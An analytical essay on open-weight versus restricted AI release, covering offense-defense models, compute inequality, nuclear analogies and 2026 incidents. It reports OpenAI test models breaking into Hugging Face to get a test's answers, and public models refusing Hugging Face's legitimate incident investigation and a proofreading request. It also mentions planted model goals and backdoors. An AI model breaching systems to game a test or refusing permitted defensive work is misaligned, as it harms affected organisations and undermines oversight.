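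People with no hacking skill have used AI to harm others too. Around New Year 2026, users of X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, most of them women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. People could already do this with photo-editing software, one person at a time, but Grok let anyone do it in seconds and post the result publicly. xAI hosts Grok, so it could have blocked these requests from the start.

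Some incidents had no malicious attacker. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real computer systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

Most known attackers wanted money or secrets. Thieves need working banks and spies need rival governments that are still sending messages, so both have reasons to avoid a catastrophe. Their restraint is poor evidence of how the few people who would want a catastrophe would act.

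### Why a quiet record is weak evidence

ChatGPT appeared four years ago, and no one has used a widely available model to cause a catastrophe. This is evidence against the prediction that the models of 2023 would bring mass death within a year or two. It is much weaker evidence about the future, because the risk per user changes as models improve.

Two AI models have solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". The test contained no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Years of experience with weaker models, which would have failed this test, cannot show what people will do with models that pass it.

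The cyberattacks of 2026 show that harm can be increasing before reports reflect it. In September software makers were repairing flaws at a record rate, but a comparable rise in attacks had yet to appear. It still had not appeared by 3 November, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. On 24 November the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. The delay could be longer for a biological attack, since someone might spend many months preparing one with a new model before anybody else noticed.

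## Does broad access take away the advantage of the few?

Most of the organisations that people attacked with AI this autumn could have used much the same AI to defend themselves. Supporters of broad access see this as its main advantage. Like OpenAI's founders, they hope that the many who have AI will stop the occasional bad actor.

### The argument that many holders check one another

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued against a proposal for governments to license the developers of the most capable models. He reasoned that nobody can make a general-purpose model that is incapable of harm, just as nobody can make a computer that cannot send a blackmail threat. A regulator who wants certainty must therefore keep people away from the model itself and offer them only a filtered service. The few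 people with the full model can retrain it, study its workings and use it without filters, which gives them far more power than the service's customers. Howard thinks the rules are unnecessary if AI is only moderately important, and that no society could live with such a gap if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, which is the case the rules are meant for.

Howard also did not expect licensing to keep AI away from dangerous people. Weights are only numbers, and criminals can get a copy through theft, bribery or blackmail. People who crave power can seek jobs at the licensed companies or on the licensing board. He would rather rely on the majority, who he thought would "use these models to create, and to protect". He argued that if AI can exploit a weak point, it can also help people find it first. If someone could make a pathogen with a benchtop DNA printer, securing all the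 printers would be a big job, but smaller and less invasive than policing all the world's computers.

Howard's point about who ends up in control is strong because it doesn't depend on today's executives having bad intentions. Other parts of the essay are weaker. Howard asks how much safer readers would feel if the world's best experts on computer security and biological weapons had full access to AI. That supports giving those experts access, which restricted release can do, though somebody then has to choose them. He also thought there was plenty of time, citing an estimate that transformative AI had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. Progress since then has made that estimate very hard to defend.

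Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, the site where Moonshot and many other developers publish their models. In 2023 he told TIME that the biggest risk was a few people controlling both the power and the understanding of AI. Understanding a model helps in finding secret loyalties, since the auditors who found a model's planted goal had its weights and training data. Publishing a model's weights lets every outsider examine them, but not the training data. Developers also choose which models to publish, and a company that had built a secretly loyal model for an army would have no reason to put it online.

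Delangue also presents Hugging Face as a counterweight to the big technology companies. According to a profile in TIME, he says it can enforce community standards that stop harmful models from spreading. That would make Hugging Face a modest central authority, with no power over copies people have already downloaded.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, does not think a balance of power is enough. *Import AI 351* (Clark, 2023) describes nine informal polls he ran on Twitter. In all nine, most people preferred a ten-year delay in highly advanced AI to a monopoly by any single group, whether a company, a government or an international body. Many people conclude that lots of companies should build lots of AIs, so that none becomes much stronger than the others. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) warns that where attacking is easier than defending, there is a constant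 risk of catastrophe, and also a risk that someone will offer to protect everybody and then stay in charge for good.

Buterin's alternative, in *My techno-optimism* (2023), is to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves without relying on a central authority. He compares them to the mountains that helped Switzerland stay independent and leave much of its power with its cantons. He contrasts this with the open steppes of Eurasia, which were easy to invade and where no similar state developed. Buterin distrusts central protectors partly because their mistakes affect everyone. He points out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

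This is the best version of the case for broad access because it includes the condition the case needs, that defence is easy enough for many holders to check one another. Whether defence is that easy depends on the kind of attack.

Groups with equal access also have to act together to stop an attacker. If ten groups have equally good AI and one attacks, the other nine outmatch it by nine to one only if they notice the attack, agree on who is responsible and respond before it is over. Some might stand aside while a rival suffered, or join the side they expected to win, as soldiers sometimes do during a coup.

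### The July letter and Amodei's reply

The argument became a public dispute in July 2026. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) described it as close to the world's leading closed models. Moonshot planned to publish the weights later that month. Meanwhile, US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

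Twenty-five companies and other organisations responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* credits Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, with leading the effort. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft guided it, and counts 235 companies that eventually signed. Google and OpenAI signed late, which left Anthropic as the only leading AI developer that had not signed.

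The signatories accepted that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect and rehearse attacks. They added that keeping a model closed does not make it safe, because thieves can steal it and it can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If a country relies on a few such models, each is a single point of failure.

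A recent event supported the last argument: one government order had taken two Anthropic models away from every customer the month before. The argument about defenders holds for hacking, where attackers already have good AI, but not for a model better than anything they have. The letter also discusses only cyberattacks, where defence has the best prospects, and does not mention biological weapons.

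Amodei answered in a statement for Anthropic on 27 July, the day Moonshot published the weights. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that stopping legitimate American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop terrorists, since they are unlikely to be among those businesses. He agreed with much of the letter, but not that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it "at least as likely" that it would help attackers more.

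Amodei's example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials. He wrote that defence would take years even in the best case, and cited Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried Covid vaccines into production. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions. The signatories had written that open models broaden defence, and Amodei was answering the stronger claim that defence always gains more than attack. But their policy makes sense only if defence gains enough to outweigh the extra attacks.

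Publishing weights would do nothing about Amodei's greatest fear, an authoritarian government with the best AI, because such a government could reserve its own model for its army and secret police. The argument that many holders of AI would check one another depends on their having AI roughly as good as the best.

Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips that run open-weight models, and CNBC's *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on what Nvidia's open-source power grab really means* (2026) describes a strategy of giving software away and earning money from what it runs on. Microsoft and Amazon, which also signed, rent out computers. *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) puts Hugging Face's recurring revenue at more than $100 million a year. On the other side, Anthropic sells hosted models. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and according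 to Axios it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Neither side's position exactly matched its commercial interests. Google and OpenAI signed although they depend on selling hosted models, and Amodei opposed a ban that would have protected his company from competition. But he did support keeping advanced chips out of China and stopping other companies from using Claude's answers on an industrial scale to train their models, and both measures would also slow his competitors. Commercial motives are a reason to check both arguments, but they don't show which is right.

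### When both sides get better tools

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that when attackers and defenders both invest more, in some kinds of conflict attackers gain at first and defenders gain later. For example, if two small armies fight over a long border, the defenders leave gaps and the attackers can mass their troops at one of them. If both armies are large enough, the defenders can fill the whole line, and they have the advantage of fighting from behind cover.

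The same can happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 undiscovered flaws. Attackers find each flaw with chance *a*, and defenders find and fix each one with chance *d*. Attackers can use only the flaws that they find and the defenders miss, so on average

*usable flaws = 100 × a × (1 − d).*

If both sides are equally good at finding flaws, there are 9 usable flaws when *a* and *d* are 0.1, 25 when they are 0.5, and 9 again when they are 0.9. Improvements help attackers at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later, defenders have found nearly all the flaws, so attackers have little left to exploit.

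The formula can also compare ways of sharing AI. The table uses illustrative figures, in which a side without AI finds 10% of the flaws, a side with fairly good AI finds 50%, and a side with excellent AI finds 90%.

| Who has the AI | *a* | *d* | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Only the attackers (excellent AI) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 81 |
| Everyone (fairly good AI) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 |
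| Everyone (excellent AI) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Only the defenders (excellent AI) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

If only a malicious group has excellent AI, giving the same AI to everyone reduces the number of usable flaws from 81 to 9, which is the gain Howard hopes for. But if nobody has the AI yet, releasing a fairly good version to everyone raises the number from 9 to 25. It is safest to give defenders the AI first, as Anthropic tried to do with Glasswing, provided the recipients really are defenders.

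Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that the flaws attackers find are unrelated to the flaws defenders find. If both use the same model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defenders. In the extreme case, both find exactly the same flaws, and if defenders fix them in time, attackers have none left to use. This is a good argument for giving defenders the same model that attackers use.

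Other complications help attackers. Many organisations are slow to install repairs after a flaw is found. If defenders find 90% of the flaws but fix only half of those, *d* is 0.45 and attackers with excellent AI have about 50 flaws to use. Programmers also keep adding new flaws, which the simple model leaves out. An attacker may need only one flaw. With both chances at 0.9, attackers would almost certainly have at least one. Even with both at 0.99, they would have at least one about 63% of the time, if each flaw is independent of the others.

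It is unclear where the world is on this curve. The rise in AI-assisted attacks this autumn could mean that it is on the early part, where better tools still favour attackers, or equally that defenders have good tools and are not using them.

### Why a pandemic may be different

Garfinkel and Dafoe's result that defence wins in the end requires, among other things, that a defender who fully covers a point can stop an attack there, and that with enough investment the defender can cover every point. They doubted that this was true of missile attacks on a ship, since the defensive missiles would get in one another's way long before they filled the sky. Suppose each defensive missile destroys its target half the time, and every attacking missile that survives hits the ship. Equal increases in investment then make things worse for the ship. If ten missiles face ten defensive ones, five get through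 on average, and if 100 face 100, 50 get through.

They left attacks with pathogens to future work, but there are reasons to think a pandemic would resemble the missiles more than the software. A programmer can send a repair to millions of computers before anyone uses the flaw, but nobody can vaccinate the world in advance against every virus that someone might design. Defenders would mostly have to wait until an attack had begun and then respond quickly.

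AI speeds up only part of that race. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise it until December. Testing and manufacturing took most of that time, so a model that cut the design time to minutes would have saved only a few days. Meanwhile, an outbreak that starts with 100 infections and doubles every five days will pass 100 million in 100 days unless something slows it.

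These are reasons to take Amodei's example seriously, although the attacker would face obstacles that AI cannot easily remove, such as laboratory work. The example is a weaker objection to Buterin than to the letter, because he wants defences that work on many diseases and are in place before an attack, such as air filters, ultraviolet light that kills germs and cheap devices that detect viruses in the air. He imagines a new pandemic in 2042 that fades within two months, because ventilation has already slowed it and about 60% of people wear a mask when their air tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive.

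To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. Clean air might halve that to 1.5, and masks and staying at home might prevent 40% of the remaining infections, bringing it down to 0.9. Each round of infections would then be smaller than the one before, and the outbreak would die out without a vaccine.

Protection of this kind could make biology a field that favours defence. But it would come from equipment in buildings, so people would benefit whether or not they had access to advanced AI. The equipment would also take years to install, whereas a developer can publish a model in an afternoon. Broad access to a dangerous model would be much safer after the filters were in place than before.

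### The same model on eight chips and on 100,000

Even where defence is easy, two groups with the same model may be very unequal. Suppose one runs it on 100,000 chips and the other on eight, the usual number in a single AI server. Sharing the weights leaves this 12,500-to-1 gap in compute unchanged. The smaller group would need about 34 years to do as much computing as the larger one does in a day.

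Compute matters because a group with more of it can run more copies of a model at once and let each work longer on a problem. Suppose one chip has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a particular software flaw in a day. Eight chips have a 0.08% chance of finding it that day, while 100,000 chips are almost certain to. If the attacker has 100,000 chips and the defender has eight, *a* in the earlier formula is nearly 1 and *d* is nearly 0. Almost every flaw that hard to find would then be available to the attacker, even though both sides have the same model.

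The gap matters much less for easy problems. If one chip had a 10% chance of finding the flaw in a day, eight chips would find it 57% of the time, and the other 99,992 would add only 43 percentage points. A shared model makes people nearly equal in everyday tasks, such as checking a contract or fixing a common programming mistake, but leaves them far behind in the hardest tasks, where a small group seeking power would most want an advantage. The owner of the larger cluster can also use it to train the next model and keep that model private.

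Amodei made a similar point in August. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he said AI tends to concentrate power because models improve as developers put more resources into them. In his view, open weights are somewhat better but only shift power to whoever has the most compute. His own company, Anthropic, has a great deal of compute, so his criticism applies to it as well as to its competitors.

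People who don't sell access to a hosted model have reached the same conclusion. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, told Knight (2023) that openness does not "democratize" AI. She and her co-researchers found that large companies had used supposedly open technology to strengthen their position. The human labour needed to refine a model is another resource that usually only big companies can afford.

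Supporters of open weights reply that a university or small company can do useful work with modest means because, as the think tank Chatham House points out, adapting an existing model often costs far less than training a new one. Users of an open-weight model can also choose who runs it for them. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, describes what can happen without that choice. He recalls an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a customer appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected.

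Small defenders can also combine their efforts. If 12,500 groups with eight chips each divided the search for flaws among themselves and shared what they found, they would match the owner of 100,000 chips. This works well for widely used software, because one group's repair protects everyone who installs it, but poorly for a political party or newspaper facing a powerful opponent, because others are unlikely to lend it their computers. Howard went further and suggested that people could train large models together over the internet with the graphics chips in their gaming computers. That would be very difficult with a model the size of Kimi K3, because thousands of computers would have to exchange data constantly.

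The signatories of the July letter asked the government to expand access to compute for startups and researchers. Konwinski wants public and charitable money to fund a research commons that gives independent scientists compute on the scale of the leading companies. He admits even a well-funded commons would not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes scarcity will lead its researchers to better ideas. Both proposals are based on Amodei's premise that weights alone are not enough, and would spread compute as well. Amodei would rather use institutions such as the courts to limit the owners' power. The two approaches are compatible, though courts are more useful to people who have no chips.

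### Would more holders bring restraint?

Weaker parties do not always need equality to be safe. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that the slow spread of nuclear weapons might make the world more peaceful. A country with a few warheads that can survive a surprise attack can still destroy several of its enemy's cities. No gain would be worth that loss, so even an enemy with a hundred times as many warheads may not dare to attack. Waltz thought even reckless leaders would see this, because the consequences of a mistake would be so obvious. If he was right and AI works the same way, many holders of AI would restrain one another despite the gap in compute.

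Scott Sagan, another political scientist, replied that organisations, not perfectly rational leaders, control the weapons. Officers may favour attacking a rival before it is ready, or fail to protect their own weapons from a first strike. Accidents also happen in even the most careful armed forces. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed fighters before an officer stopped them on the runway.

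Sagan and Waltz set out their disagreement in their 1995 book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, and later events have not settled it. India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Sagan took this as evidence that the weapons had not prevented a war, while Waltz thought they had kept it small. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and no two of them have fought a full-scale war. This gives Waltz some support, but the number of countries is small and, as Duluth suggests, luck played some part.

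Waltz's argument applies better to a world in which a few states have advanced AI than to one in which everybody does. He assumed that anyone with the bomb would have a country to lose, and that victims would know whom to punish. A terrorist may have no country and no wish to survive, and Buterin notes that a virus, unlike a nuclear missile, need not reveal who released it. Waltz also assumed a gradual spread that gave each new nuclear state time to learn caution. It took about 60 years for nine countries to get the bomb, while thousands of people could download Kimi K3 on its first day.

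Sagan's argument applies more easily to AI. Every additional holder is another organisation that can make a mistake, and AI agents can act before anyone has time to stop them. Several companies' models have already broken into real computer systems by accident during tests.

Even when deterrence prevents war, states must pay for the weapons. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* analyses a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are then enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because each must arm heavily to deter the other and any war is large. If AI shifted the world from a large defensive advantage to a moderate offensive one, giving more actors access to it would not undo the harm.

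The nuclear comparison understates how much broad access can help defenders. AI can repair the flaw that an attacker was going to use, while a warhead can be used to threaten retaliation but cannot stop another warhead. This is one reason Howard objects to the word "proliferation". Another is that people normally call copying software "sharing" or "installing", and most of them benefit from it. But the comparison also overstates how much protection broad access gives. A few warheads are enough to deter almost anyone, but nobody knows of an amount of AI that would make its owner similarly safe from a rival with 12,500 times the compute.

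The nuclear balance also protects only those who hold the weapons. North Korea's bombs may well deter a foreign invasion, but they don't protect North Koreans from their own government. The same would be true of a balance between the autocratic blocs that Amodei imagines.

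## What happens to those who lack the technology when others have it?

Almost nobody can use the best AI model on the day its developers finish it. How much that matters depends on how long those with access keep their lead and how they use it.

### Four levels of access

In 2026 developers are releasing their most capable models in stages and withholding some entirely. In July OpenAI was testing a research prototype that it did not intend to release. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to approved organisations through Project Glasswing, and Fable 5 to the public. According to the think tank ORF Middle East, Fable 5 is the same model with safety filters. People who want a model without a provider's filters can download an open-weight one, such as Kimi K3 or GLM 5.2, from the Beijing companies Moonshot and Z.ai respectively.

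| Level | Examples in 2026 | Who can use it | Wait until the next level down gets something similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model | OpenAI's research prototype | Some of the developer's staff | Unknown |
| Restricted release | Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 | About 200 approved organisations | About two months, but with filters |
| Filtered public model | Fable 5 | Most people with an internet connection | Perhaps a few months for general work, longer for hacking |
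| Open-weight model | GLM 5.2, Kimi K3 | Anyone with enough compute | None |

These waits are rough estimates from release dates. Glasswing's first partners received Mythos Preview in April, and the public got Fable 5 in June. But the filters block much of the security work the partners want the model for, so an outsider who needs those abilities must wait for another company to offer them. In June, Anthropic forecast that many companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. If so, the wait would end between December 2026 and June 2027, and the first partners would have had a lead of 8 to 14 months. In late August, more than 100 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

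The time lag between public and open-weight models is harder to measure. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report that GLM 5.2, released in mid-June, was on a par with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Researchers had published tests of GPT-5.5 on 11 May, so GLM 5.2 was at least five weeks behind it. Open-weight models may be further behind in hacking, as Kimi K3 was in the British test.

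Models a few months apart can differ greatly in ability. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes results from May tests of how often models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview succeeded with 157 of 898 flaws, GPT-5.5 with 120, its predecessor GPT-5.4 with 54, and every other model with fewer than 15. A defender with only one of those weakest models could have reproduced less than a tenth as many attacks as someone with Mythos Preview.

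### Who is on the lists

According to ORF Middle East, Anthropic consults the US government in choosing Glasswing's members from among cyber defenders and operators of critical infrastructure, and does not publish the list. The think tank puts membership at roughly 150 organisations, while Anthropic's June figures add up to about 200. OpenAI has a similar programme. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. Two customers can therefore get different abilities from the same model.

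Most of the world is outside these programmes. ORF Middle East describes their coverage of poorer countries as thin and by invitation only, and says a hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta would have only publicly available tools to respond to an attack. Even in rich countries, few organisations qualify. If 200,000 organisations need such tools, the low end of what Anthropic expects, a list of 200 covers one in a thousand.

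Those left out can still gain from the delay if the holders use it to repair software that everyone runs. Suppose Glasswing's partners fix a flaw in a common operating system in month four, and attackers get a comparable model in month ten. A hospital then has six months to install the repair. The delay helps much less with the hospital's own booking system, which a local contractor wrote and no partner has examined, so its flaws will still be there when attackers get the model.

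### Hugging Face in July 2026

Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, was on none of these lists when an AI system broke into part of its network. The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company's own AI monitoring helped detect it. Staff then had to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events.

Hugging Face's staff first asked Anthropic's public models, Opus and Fable, to help investigate the attack, but the models "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The attack log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff switched to GLM 5.2 and did in hours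 what would usually have taken days. They ran the model on the company's own machines, so they did not have to send the stolen credentials in the log to an outside provider.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out that month, and the unreleased prototype. The company had been testing the models' hacking skills with their usual refusals reduced, and they had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. It has since shut down and encrypted the prototype. In August OpenAI said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

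Willison thinks the incident is the best evidence yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to protect. He sees a risk that the limits on American models, which are meant to make people safer, do the opposite. Fable 5 refused even to proofread his article about the attack and passed him to a weaker model. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, also argued that the safeguards had hindered the defence. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, adds that if Washington had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have been left with only the models that refused.

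On another reading, the trouble began with those who had the most advanced technology. Only OpenAI had access to one of the attacking models, and it had reduced safeguards that its customers cannot switch off. OpenAI is among the world's richest and most experienced AI companies, yet it lost control of a test. This weakens the assumption that a model is safe because only a few experts have it. But it doesn't justify giving more people such models without safeguards, since each additional holder could have an accident too.

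Both readings are right, because OpenAI's failure to contain its models and the refusals that hindered Hugging Face were separate problems with different remedies. The refusals did Hugging Face fairly little harm because it had already detected the intruder and had the engineers and computers to run a free substitute that was good enough. A small clinic would have had neither the engineers nor the computers. Reading a log is also easier than keeping an attacker out, so GLM 5.2's success does not show that it could have stopped the stronger models. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", although its business depends on open ones.

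OpenAI added Hugging Face to its list of trusted defenders after the attack. ORF Middle East points out that this does not help the next victim, whom nobody can identify in advance. A provider that screens requests by content will refuse some defenders, while screening by identity requires it to approve customers before an emergency.

### Losing a model that others control

Depending on somebody else's AI model is a separate weakness from lacking access to one. Users are better off while they have the model, but if the provider or a government takes it away, they may be worse off than if they had never used it, because people who have never had advanced AI still have their old staff and methods.

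The clearest case so far is the US government's order of June 2026, issued days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the order barred citizens of allied countries, and even Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, so Americans lost them too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls for such a purpose. Anthropic said the government had given no detailed written support for its position. According to DW, the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

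The damage was probably modest. Fable 5 was so new that few organisations could have rebuilt their work around it, and Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. Access returned after 19 days. A company that gains $100 each day it can use a model would gain $34,600 over a year with one 19-day interruption. The interruption would have to cost more than about $1,800 a day to cancel that gain, a risk most businesses would accept.

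The calculation is less reassuring for a ministry or an army because it assumes that the interruption comes at a random time. A government that wants to pressure another country can choose the moment when losing the model would do the most harm. The loss per day also grows as people forget how to do the work themselves. An interruption can happen even if no one decides to withdraw the model. Hugging Face's Clément Delangue told Forlini that defenders cannot have tools refusing to examine evidence, or a provider flagging their account, in the middle of an attack.

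The order showed customers abroad that an alliance with the United States did not guarantee access. ORF Middle East, writing about American restrictions more generally, concluded that most countries should base their cyber defence on open models and help pay for developing them. This is one think tank's advice, and it does not show how many foreign customers have left American providers. The reasoning has appeal well beyond the Middle East. Constantin (2026) remarks in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that Anthropic, which did not sign July's open-weights letter, had made the same argument on its own behalf in June.

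A country that downloads a model cannot lose it through a foreign order. But the country still depends on foreigners for most of the chips that run the model, and for better versions if it cannot train its own. It also has to trust the developer. Sherman, who opposes a simple ban on Chinese models, accepts that they could contain backdoors, which are flaws planted for later use. A government that moved from Fable 5 to GLM 5.2 would be less exposed to orders from Washington but more exposed to any flaw Z.ai had hidden or been made to hide.

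### Flaws that few people can assess

The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI of 5 December describes a more extreme inequality. Everyone who uses the internet relies on cryptography, and a few people now know of weaknesses in it that the rest cannot examine. The companies wrote that they had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. They gave no exact dates for the discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell how long the companies have known about the weaknesses.

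Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the finding was new and valid but would not name the algorithms. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts. No other government has publicly said that it knows the details.

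Secrecy is easy to defend here because the companies cannot repair every computer in the world on the day they publish an attack. The NSA (2026), the US agency that both breaks codes and protects government systems, warned on 2 December that some devices have cryptography built in so deeply that their owners may have to replace the hardware. If the companies published their methods now, attackers could start work at once while defenders spent years replacing equipment. The companies' advice is also useful without the details, because people can switch to the newer *post-quantum* standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. These standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

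In July Anthropic's researchers published less dangerous attacks on two cryptographic methods, neither of which affected systems in use. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) explained that anyone could check the more complete attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovered secret keys. This time outsiders have no code to run. Both companies are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. This is sensible, but it will make it harder for independent cryptographers to check the claims with those models.

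The secrecy immediately left outsiders unable to tell whether the discoveries break the affected methods or only make them somewhat weaker than cryptographers had thought. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes a week of increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks were only days or weeks from being vulnerable.

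That difference matters to anyone with long-lived secrets, because an attacker can record encrypted data today and decrypt it years later. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose. Data is at risk if

*years it must stay secret + years until its owner switches > years until someone can break the old encryption.*

If a clinic must keep its records private for 30 years and needs four years to switch to new encryption, the records are safe only if the old encryption lasts at least 34 years. The clinic can estimate how long it needs privacy and how long switching will take, but only people who know the old encryption's flaws can make an informed estimate of how long it will last. The clinic therefore cannot judge whether to spend its money on switching faster or on something else. Switching also doesn't protect data that someone has already copied.

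The companies that know most are moving quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching to post-quantum protection several years from now, but have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. Britain has kept its public deadline for the highest-priority systems at the end of 2030, three and a half years later. A company can move faster than a country, and about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. Even so, an outsider might reasonably give more weight to the companies' actions than to their assurance that there is no immediate threat.

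*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure of flaws in systems people use, particularly when defenders need time. But Goldwasser, a cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, attributes much of cryptography's strength to decades of open research and review, and does not believe that a few AI companies or one country can contain a mathematical discovery. If she is right, secrecy gives defenders time before somebody else finds the same flaws, and its value depends on how much of that time they use. Two companies have already found weaknesses separately within months of each other, which suggests that a third could.

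Secrecy also does harm that does not depend on anyone's bad intentions. The NSA, which reads other countries' messages to collect foreign intelligence, has learned of weaknesses in the cryptography that may protect those messages. There is no public evidence that it has used these weaknesses. But even if the NSA never reads their messages, its position comes close to domination, because people abroad cannot check what it does and have no vote on who runs it.

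### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years only the United States had the atomic bomb. It tested the first one on 16 July 1945 and within a month dropped two on Japan, killing between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of the year. These are still the only nuclear attacks in history, and Japan had no atomic bomb to retaliate with.

After the war the United States used its advantage much less than it might have. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote that a truly realistic America would destroy the capacity of any untrusted country that began to make atomic weapons. President Harry Truman did not attack the Soviet Union, and in 1946 his government offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the talks failed. When Soviet forces blockaded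 West Berlin in 1948, Truman supplied the city by air. He also sent bombers to Britain of the type that had attacked Hiroshima. This looked like a nuclear threat, but the aircraft he sent could not carry atomic bombs.

This restraint is encouraging, but it was partly a result of weakness. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, probably too few to defeat the Soviet Union, whose army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. Soviet leaders acted accordingly, tightening their hold on eastern Europe and beginning the Berlin blockade before they had a bomb. The American monopoly did not let the United States dictate to a strong opponent, though Japan, already close to defeat, had lacked the strength to protect itself in this way.

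Allies also lost access. British scientists had helped build the bomb, and Britain expected the cooperation to continue, but Congress passed a law in 1946 that ended it. The British government then decided to make its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Foreign customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 had far less at stake, but they also learned that a partner's domestic law could cut them off.

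The American nuclear monopoly ended sooner than the United States expected. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Spies, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had passed on the design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, though Soviet engineers still had to produce the plutonium. Someone who stole an AI model's weights could run the model as soon as they had enough chips. Even without theft, Anthropic's forecast implies a lead of 8 to 14 months for Mythos Preview, much shorter than the American lead in nuclear weapons.

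A shorter lead leaves less time for abuse, but AI can be much easier to abuse in secret than an atomic bomb. Truman could not have used a bomb without the whole world knowing, and he would have had to answer to voters and allies. Codebreaking during the same war is a closer parallel to the December discoveries. Britain read German Enigma messages, and most of the public did not learn of it until the 1970s.

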